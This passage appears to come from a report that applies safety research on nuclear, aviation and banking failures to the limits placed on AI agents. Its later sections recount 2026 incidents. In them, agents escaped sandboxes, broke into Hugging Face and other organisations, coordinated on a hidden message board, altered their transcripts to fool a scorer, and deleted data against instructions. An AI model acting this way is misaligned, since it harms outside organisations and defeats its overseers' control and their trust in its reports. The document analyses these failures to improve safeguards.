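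Another part of the high-reliability research transfers badly to agents. The researchers admired workers who broke a foolish rule to keep an operation safe. Leveson and colleagues replied that workers who ignore procedures have also caused many accidents, and that people can usually tell the two cases apart only afterwards. A deployer faces the same problem when an agent ignores a payment limit because the limit seems pointless. The sailor's authority is safer because he can stop a landing but can't order one. An agent could similarly be free to halt its own work or hold a payment, but not to release one.

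### Sagan's nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records on US nuclear weapons. None of the weapons had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support high reliability theory. If Perrow was right, the records should still contain serious near misses, including some that safeguards had helped to cause.

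Sagan found several near misses that outsiders had not known about. In one well-known false alarm, in November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

In *Limits of safety*, an abstract of his research, Sagan gave three reasons why nuclear organisations can't be perfectly safe. Backup devices in a complex organisation often share a hidden weakness, and failures spread quickly because its parts are tightly coupled. The organisation's members also have their own interests, which limit what it learns from near misses. For example, an officer whose unit nearly caused a disaster may prefer a report that leaves out the unit's role.

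Sagan thought the military's record with nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better, but he did not consider the military incompetent. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that it had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected.

Leveson and colleagues doubted that near misses could settle the matter. The 1979 alarm shows both that a mistake could put a false attack on the screens and that the officers' checks exposed it within minutes. Anyone using near misses as evidence has to ask how many barriers were left when the event stopped, and whether the one that worked was designed to stop it. In the invoice example, a payment tool that checks who owns the credential would have stopped the agent by design, whereas being stopped by an expired credential would have been luck.

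### Barriers that fail together

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes come from mistakes on the day, such as a clerk approving the wrong bill. Reason called others latent conditions, which managers or designers may have created years before, for instance by hiring too few clerks.

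The picture encourages people to add slices, and the arithmetic seems to support them. Suppose the manufacturer has three barriers against payments to a wrong account: the payment tool, an automated check and a clerk. If each fails one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand.

But all three may compare the payment with the same supplier record. If that record contains a wrong account number, it misleads the payment tool, the automated check and the clerk at once. Suppose such common causes account for a tenth of each barrier's failures. Then 1% of the time a single cause defeats all three, and each barrier fails separately another 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is now

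0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.010729,

or about 1.07%, which is nearly eleven times as high. In a million attempts, about 10,700 wrong payments would get through instead of 1,000.

| Barriers | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.10% |
| Three | One in ten | 1.07% |
| Four | One in ten, affecting all four | 1.01% |
| Three | One in twenty | 0.59% |

Adding a fourth barrier that relies on the same supplier record as the other three hardly helps. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause helps far more, and it may take only a phone call to the supplier, using a number that doesn't come from that record.

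Adding barriers can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Sagan warned that more guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. Besides common-cause failures, he worried about shirking, where each guard relies on the others, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a backup seal had reassured officials, but it failed along with the main one.

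Shirking can make two checkers less reliable than one. A clerk who knows that she is the only check might catch 90% of wrong payments and miss 10%. If two clerks rely on each other and each catches only 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that managers need to think carefully about how many guards to use, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of clerks and monitors, so a deployer should measure how many planted errors the whole arrangement catches before and after adding one.

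Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* abandons failure counting. Its theory, which underlies the STPA method described earlier, also covers accidents in which no part fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed after its legs unfolded and produced a brief, normal signal. The software treated this as a landing and switched off the engines, as its specification required. Spare legs or engines would not have prevented the crash. Leveson and colleagues therefore rank backup devices among the least effective and most expensive safety measures, and prefer designs that remove a hazard or simplify the system.

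*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random. (AUC, area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) The criticism fits the arithmetic better than it fits Reason's own account, in which latent conditions can weaken several barriers at once. It still matters for AI agents, because an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task will reach the holes more often than chance would suggest.

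### Sharing near misses

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that a very similar incident had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve of the same kind had stuck open, and the operators had also cut back the cooling. They noticed in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

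Before the end of 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such information. INPO also sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to examine and rate each plant. The industry's own insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Kroll and colleagues cite nuclear power among the industries that changed once companies recognised that their survival depended on safe practice.

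Unplanned shutdowns at American plants became much rarer over the following decades. But the regulator tightened its rules in the same period, and operators improved their training and equipment, so nobody can isolate the effect of peer review. The companies also had unusually good reasons to cooperate, because most sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by showing a visitor their control room. AI companies compete for the same customers, and fear of exposing trade secrets has already complicated their talks with outside evaluators.

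Aviation set up its reporting scheme after a similar failure to share information. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction about their altitude. Six weeks earlier, a crew from a different airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

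The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names and publishes what other crews need to know. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for the scheme but does not run it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

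The scheme keeps the job of learning from mistakes separate from the job of punishing them. Under such rules, a clerk who left her credential in a shared folder would be more likely to admit it, as would a researcher at an AI company whose sandbox had leaked. But voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. If reports of a certain mistake double, pilots may be making it twice as often or may only have become more willing to report it. A company can use an agent's logs to count how often a mistake happens, and staff reports to learn how the conditions for it came about.

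### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, an error in its automated trading system cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how each kind of safeguard failed.

A technician had installed new software on seven of the eight computers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. When trading opened, the eighth computer ran a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades.

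Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Its main monitoring tool showed the positions growing but did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

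Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened, but Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven computers that were working correctly, and those computers then began making the same error. If the loss built up evenly, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of the loss.

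In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones.

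According to the SEC, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight's software did not pursue instrumental goals, but the deployer of an AI agent can check for the same weaknesses: a limit that only appears in a report, a warning that goes to an inbox nobody reads, and staff who have never been told when to shut the system down.

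### The Boeing 737 MAX

Knight had checked its own compliance, and aircraft makers in the United States similarly do part of the regulator's checking. The FAA can't employ enough specialists to examine every component of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Manufacturers have built many very safe aircraft under this arrangement.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from one sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it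 was safe. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences.

Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA officials assessing it. They also described pressure on the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the regulator. Authorities grounded the aircraft for well over a year. Boeing redesigned the software to compare both sensors, and in December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over choosing and supervising such employees.

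An approver needs to know about every change that would alter the decision. The tanker's record was evidence about a different system, much as a good record for an agent that can only flag invoices is weak evidence about one that can pay them. AI evaluators who work inside a company are in a better position than Boeing's delegates because they don't depend on it for a career, but they still depend on it for information.

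### Hazards that look for gaps

Most industrial safety figures assume that equipment does not pursue goals. A relief valve may stick, but it does not try other ways to stay open. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to test 15 models on two benchmarks. It found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability. The tests covered natural variation and ordinary faults, but not deliberate attacks.

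One of their measures shows why reliability matters for setting limits. They run each task several times, and an agent that succeeds with probability p scores (2p − 1)² for consistency on that task. Suppose one invoice agent handles every domestic bill correctly and always fails on foreign ones, which make up a tenth of bills. It scores 1 on every task. Another agent fails at random on one bill in ten, whatever the kind, and scores (0.8)² = 0.64. Both are right 90% of the time. A deployer can remove all of the consistent agent's errors by sending foreign bills to a clerk, but no such limit would help with the other agent.

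Controls on people are a closer comparison for AI safeguards than controls on equipment, because even a perfectly consistent agent may look for a way around its checks. Banks have long divided duties so that nobody can complete and conceal a fraud alone. One employee enters a large payment, another releases it, and someone from a different department compares the bank's records with its accounts. Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave, since a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when a colleague takes over.

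The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 because it had not applied this rule. A trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, ran both the trading desk and the office that recorded and settled its trades, which let him hide losses of £827 million. In 1994, internal auditors had recommended separating the two jobs, but the bank did not do so.

Division of duties makes theft less likely. Suppose a bank has 50 employees who can make large payments, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being dishonest. If any of them can act alone, theft is possible when the bank has at least one dishonest employee, and the chance of that is about 4.9%. If a theft takes two dishonest employees, the chance that the bank has enough of them falls to about 0.12%. The second figure is higher in practice, because thieves recruit each other.

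An AI company could copy the scheme by having one agent prepare payments and another approve them. If both agents run on the same model, the approval is less independent, because whatever leads the first agent to misjudge a payment will often mislead the approver too. This is the kind of common cause that made three barriers fail eleven times as often. An agent built on a different developer's model would be a better approver, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text, so a person or a simple fixed rule gives more independence.

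The comparison with bank staff has other limits. The risk of dismissal and prison deters many employees who might otherwise steal, but nobody knows whether anything comparable would restrain an AI agent. A bank can also contact an applicant's past employers, whereas a new model has no work history to check.

In other respects agents are easier to control than people. A deployer can record everything an agent does and put it through a thousand staged temptations before deployment, which a bank could not do with its cashiers, as long as the deployer allows for the possibility that the model recognises the test. It can also give an agent two weeks' leave at any time and have clerks take over its work, which would show whether the agent has been hiding errors or relying on access that nobody approved.

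Nuclear plants test their defences against people as well as faults, and in the security tests a mock attack force tries to get past the guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* reports that each American plant used to face such a test about once every eight years, and that the regulator increased this to about once every three years after 2001. A plant's fences change slowly enough for that interval to make sense. If a deployer received a new model every three months and tested its barriers every three years, eleven out of twelve models would go untested.

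### Lessons that AI developers have not absorbed

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the organisational mistakes behind earlier disasters. They describe six lessons that developers have not learned.

| Mistake | Earlier example | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging risk | Knowledge of the shuttle's safe temperature range did not reach the decision | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
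| Rewarding the wrong things | Business pressure at Boeing | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant rush | The Soviet Union hurried the construction of its reactors | Talk of a race justifies short release cycles |
| Suppressing bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Trusting safe parts to make a safe whole | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
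| Passing responsibility down | The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of an organisation that detected a risk but did not reduce it. Its risk department found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

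The safety driver in Uber's self-driving car was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. After the car killed a cyclist, prosecutors charged the driver, even though the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame in this way. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments a day is in a similar position. If something goes wrong, her employer can point to her signature, even though she had no realistic chance of preventing it.

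Rushing development can save little time and make the result less safe. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return astronauts to the Moon and found that attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work. The attempts also made the design much less safe. This finding comes from one model of one programme, and an AI company may gain more from rushing than NASA would.

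Appointing an official critic is not enough to fix such problems. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member who played devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was not genuine. They find a more promising example in site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used those minutes, the company delays new features until it is stable. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why in a written review.

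An accounts department could adopt the same rule for its agent. For example, after three confirmed cases of unauthorised access in a month, the agent would lose its permission to make payments until someone had fixed the cause. Agreeing the rule in advance avoids an argument when the limit is reached and everyone wants the bills paid. The rule works for websites partly because a company loses money whenever its own site is down. A company has less reason to enforce the rule if its agent mostly harms outsiders.

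The table's last column relies on examples and argument, since Kroll and colleagues did not measure how common these faults are among AI developers. Some events of 2026 also fit the column poorly. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, so its safety staff evidently had some influence over releases. Kroll and colleagues place the danger in the system of people, incentives and software around AI, and reject the idea of AI risk as a disaster in itself. This approach explains a good deal about Knight and Boeing but less about an agent that searches for access, which is a reason to study bank fraud as well as reactor accidents.

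### What the survivors can prove

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that are still operating. *Organizing for Reliability* describes how the Berkeley research began with units that had to work without major incident. Leveson and colleagues object that researchers who choose organisations for their good records can't tell whether the habits they find there caused those records.

Companies can go many years without a serious accident through luck alone. Suppose 100 companies have identical safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of a serious accident in any year. After twenty years, about 36 of them will have had none, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. A researcher who studied only those 36 might conclude that weekly safety meetings had prevented accidents, without noticing that the other 64 held the same meetings.

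Rare disasters also provide little data for estimating their rate. By the rule used earlier for test runs, sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/60 per year, or one every twenty years. Aviation has far more data but a much stricter target. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate from flight records alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of components. Those calculations assume that the engineers know which failures are independent.

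Controlled comparisons could settle more, but nobody can run one group of reactors with peer review and another without it just to compare them. Reforms also tend to be introduced together after an accident, as they were after Three Mile Island, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Kroll and colleagues add that safety research can observe only one kind of error. An accident proves that the safeguards failed, but a year without accidents may mean either that they worked or that nothing tested them.

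AI developers can do better than this for some safeguards. They can give the same agent the same thousand tasks with and without a barrier and measure the difference, which no reactor operator could do. They can also disable one barrier at a time to find out whether the others fail independently. These experiments can't reproduce the pressure managers put on staff to meet deadlines, so evidence about organisations will take longer to gather. A large company could, for instance, introduce a new approval rule in a randomly chosen half of its offices and compare them with the rest after a year.

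## Whether limits hold as agents become more capable

The AI incidents of 2026 tested how well limits hold against capable agents, though nobody planned them as experiments. Most happened in training or testing, where developers often switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. Agents that customers use usually run with more safeguards, and companies publish much less about how often those agents exceed their limits.

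### The record of 2026

In the table's last column, "instrumental behaviour" means that an agent sought access or information its task had not given it. "Misconfiguration" means that people had set up the system wrongly, so the agent could do harm while roughly following its instructions.

| Case and setting | Limit relied on | Outcome | Who noticed, and when | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German programming wiki, June: OpenAI's internal agents | Sandboxes | Agents exchanged information on public pages | The wiki's moderators in June; outside researchers published it in September | Instrumental |
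| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June: OpenAI, training or testing | The portal's access controls | An agent opened non-public files | Australian authorities heard in September, about three months later | Instrumental |
| Hugging Face, July: OpenAI cyber test with reduced safeguards | A sandbox without open internet access | Agents broke into Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | Both |
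| Three outside organisations: Anthropic cyber tests | A test environment that was supposed to be offline | Claude models got into all three organisations' systems | Anthropic disclosed it in late July; the earliest case dated from April | Mainly misconfiguration |
| Meta and Google tests involving the contractor Irregular | At Meta, a similar test environment | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into an unnamed company's systems; Google's case involved Gemini | Meta confirmed its case on 5 August | Mainly misconfiguration at Meta |
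| OpenAI training run, September | A block on internet access | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI's monitoring model; OpenAI disclosed it the same month | Both |
| OpenAI's review of past activity | Various | Notices to more than 100 organisations by 26 September | OpenAI, by searching old records | Mixed |

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI sends notices to organisations even when it can't tell whether they meant their information to be public, so a notice does not prove that an agent broke in. In another case the company disclosed, a model published a researcher's access credential while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof.

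OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records. It uses roughly 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, so three months of searching would cost at least $45 million. A company that searches this hard will find more than one that doesn't, so the table can't show which developer has the safest agents. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* quotes OpenAI's explanation, which mentions models' unintended use of the internet and restrictions that were not ideal in retrospect.

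More cases came to light in the autumn. *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a warning from India's national cyber security response team about agents that reached confidential data. According to the headline of *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026), the access went undetected. By November, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) had also listed a research organisation whose non-public data an agent had accessed and a third party whose database an agent had altered. Altered records can do more damage than copied ones because the owner may keep using them.

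### How the Hugging Face break-in developed

The Hugging Face case is the best documented, and it began two months before the break-in. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files from the internet in an environment with no internet access. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried to get online, but failed. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking any other agent to upload it.

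In both cases the limit made the task impossible. Fourie would call the extra access hypothetically necessary, since the agents could not finish without it. A deployer who tightens a limit should therefore check that the agent can still do its job, or give it an acceptable way to report that it can't.

OpenAI then missed several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sets out the sequence, and the company's technical report gives the dates:

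- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cyber evaluation and decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On 5 July, a second alert led staff to find that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found.
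- On 7 July, the cyber evaluations resumed. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a weakness that nobody had known about.

Monitoring detected problems at least twice before the break-in. After the 27 June alert, the mistake was the decision to continue the evaluation. Stopping it then would have left two weeks to investigate before agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. After the second alert, staff promptly repaired what they could see, but this did not prevent the break-in.

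Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were doing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, at most a few per cent of the total. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part. The chance that an agent would misbehave depended heavily on what it had read from the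 others.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could pass tasks they had found impossible. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Gaining access as a means to a good score is a clear example of instrumental behaviour.

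The agents' conduct only partly fits Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. They sought access and information, as he predicted, but some risked failing their own task, or ended their own run, to gather information that would help the others. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive towards self-preservation, and closer to Gallow's conclusion that random goals produce no general bias towards survival.

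Some agents also tried to alter the records of their work. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined expressed interest in doing this, and about 7% of transcripts contained small alterations. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts, and they were trying to mislead it rather than the people at OpenAI, but anyone who relied on those transcripts could still have been misled.

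Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI set the terms of the review. Those terms excluded the agents' separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with access to both a system and the tool that monitors it is close to causing a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables both.

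### Mistakes in setting up tests

In Anthropic's cases, someone had left the test environment connected to the internet, but the models had been led to believe it was offline. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, by a security chief at Optiv, describes three affected organisations and names Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 among the models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest case to April.

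A model that is told to attack a practice target, and believes it is offline, has reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Checking that the environment was offline would have helped, but training the model to stay more strictly within its authority might not have, because its instructions did not match its actual environment.

Meta's case was very similar, and TechRadar traces it to the same outside testing partner as Anthropic's. Meta had rated its model's cyber risk as no higher than moderate, and the break-in happened during the testing meant to confirm that rating. The shared contractor is a common cause of failure across the industry. If three developers each have a one in twenty chance of a faulty test set-up in a given year, all three will fail in the same year about once in 8,000 years with independent set-ups, but about once in 20 years if they all use one contractor's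 set-up.

OpenAI's September incident belongs in both categories because a configuration error made the access possible and the model then used it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments before training resumed on 1 October. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

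The German wiki case shows how much depends on how a company classifies an incident. Moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page. According to Fortune, the research group Nightingale found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had learned of it and shut the agents down. OpenAI did not disclose the activity at the time. SiliconANGLE reports that the company later said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be described in research publications. If it had recorded the activity as a security incident, it would have had a procedure for telling the people affected.

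In the Medicare case, an agent got round the portal's restrictions to research public spending on medicines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the investigation found no patient records among the files the agent accessed. TechSpot adds that the agents' activity on several other Australian government sites involved only public information. Because the task had nothing to do with hacking, this case is better evidence than the cyber tests of what an agent might do in an ordinary office.

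### Agents in customers' hands

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the instructions, software and automatic reviewer that OpenAI puts around its products. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of cyber evaluation, and found that adding ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

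The hundredfold reduction suggests that rates from stripped-down tests badly overstate the risk in ChatGPT. It may not carry over to every customer, though, because it came from OpenAI's own instructions and software, and a software house that builds an invoice agent on the same model will write its own. OpenAI also measured the reduction in only one kind of evaluation.

Ordinary use can resemble the test in other ways. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and plenty of time to work on it, according to Fortune (2026). Many companies buy agents to work unattended on long, difficult tasks. Zack Korman of the security firm Embroidery told ITPro that using agents this way dramatically raises the risk.

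Published cases from customer use are mostly anecdotes. PocketOS's loss of its live database is the best-known case from 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists a case in which an agent built with OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it to stop. Rabanser and colleagues cite two earlier cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the required confirmation.

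Two further cases come from NordLayer, a company that sells a tool for monitoring agents. In the first, described in TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»*, a coding assistant needed one credential from a file that also held several passwords. It opened the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it encountered a copy of the project without the file, it searched more widely and exposed further credentials. It eventually pointed out the leak itself and recommended replacing the credentials. This is mainly misconfiguration, since someone had stored the passwords with the credential the assistant needed, but the wider search was instrumental behaviour. In the second case, an employee asked the assistant for a way past a restriction and it supplied one, so the aim came from a person.

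Anecdotes can't show how often agents break limits. The closest thing to a rate comes from OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents it uses internally. According to the newsletter AI News, attempts to circumvent restrictions, deception and hidden uncertainty each affected less than 1% of traffic across tens of millions of runs, and the monitor found no sabotage or scheming in real use. A rate below 1% could still mean many incidents, since 1% of ten million runs is 100,000. The rate also depends on how much activity was monitored. OpenAI put unmonitored activity at less than 0.1%, whereas the outside review in October estimated that between 6% and 25% of internal traffic from its more capable models was not eligible for monitoring. The two figures cover different sets of traffic, but the gap is wide enough to make the rate uncertain.

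### The AI Security Institute's two studies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published rates from more controlled conditions. In one study, it found that 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) included unsanctioned actions on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%.

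AISI's other study compared two of OpenAI's models in a simulation, so the agents' actions could not affect outsiders. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

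GPT-6 Astra looks nearly five times worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. That seems to contradict OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorised target, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The results may differ partly because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on situations similar to its own test. The model may also have recognised one test more easily than the other.

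A further possibility is that AISI counted completed attacks. To complete one, a model has to attempt it and then succeed, so

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in about 97%, they would have succeeded in 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, as AISI found. The attempt rate is invented, but it shows that the rise could come entirely from greater skill, even if the models were equally inclined to go out of bounds. The cause hardly matters to the organisation being attacked, but it matters a lot to the developer, because more training might reduce attempts, while only better barriers would reduce the success rate.

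### Whether reliability rises with capability

If more capable agents also became more dependable, part of the problem would solve itself. Rabanser and colleagues, however, found only a slight rise in overall reliability. They ran each task five times and measured four properties:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result each time.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
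- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is.

The average hides large differences. Reliability improved moderately on a benchmark of customer service tasks, such as refunds and changed bookings, but barely at all on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Models became better at estimating their overall chance of success. Their consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a task. For someone setting limits, this means that five safe runs are weaker evidence that the sixth will be safe when the agent is more capable.

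In the robustness tests, most models coped well with technical faults, but many still did worse when someone reworded the task without changing its meaning. A written instruction that works in one wording may therefore fail in another, which is a further reason to put important limits in software.

Safety gave the most encouraging results. On the customer service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, which covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks and customers' attempts to get round policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. They calculate it as

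safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity),

where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An invoice agent that makes a medium-severity mistake in 2% of tasks scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule in only 1% of tasks, but always seriously, gets the same score. The manufacturer could probably live with the first, and would need a second approval for the second.

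The evidence on rare violations is thin. After removing tasks with errors, Rabanser and colleagues had 26 customer service tasks. In the basic test, they ran each task five times, giving 130 runs per model. A model with no violations in 130 independent runs could still have a violation rate of about 2%, and repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. A language model judged the violations, which adds errors.

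These results are compatible with AISI's. A newer model can follow stated rules better in routine work and still be more dangerous when it has a hard task, weak safeguards and a target it can reach. The customer service benchmark tests routine work, while AISI's simulation is closer to the more dangerous situation.

### Ordinary security or growing capability

Many security specialists think the 2026 incidents can be explained without new theory. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that the word "rogue" excuses poor engineering. He argued that an agent that behaves unpredictably is nearly always doing what its developers optimised it to do, in a way they didn't anticipate. He wants network blocks instead of written instructions, read-only access by default, and human approval before anything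 destructive. Companies that sell security products have an interest in this view, but the record gives it a lot of support. A working network block would have stopped the Anthropic and Meta cases, correct settings would have prevented the September incident, and an earlier stop might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

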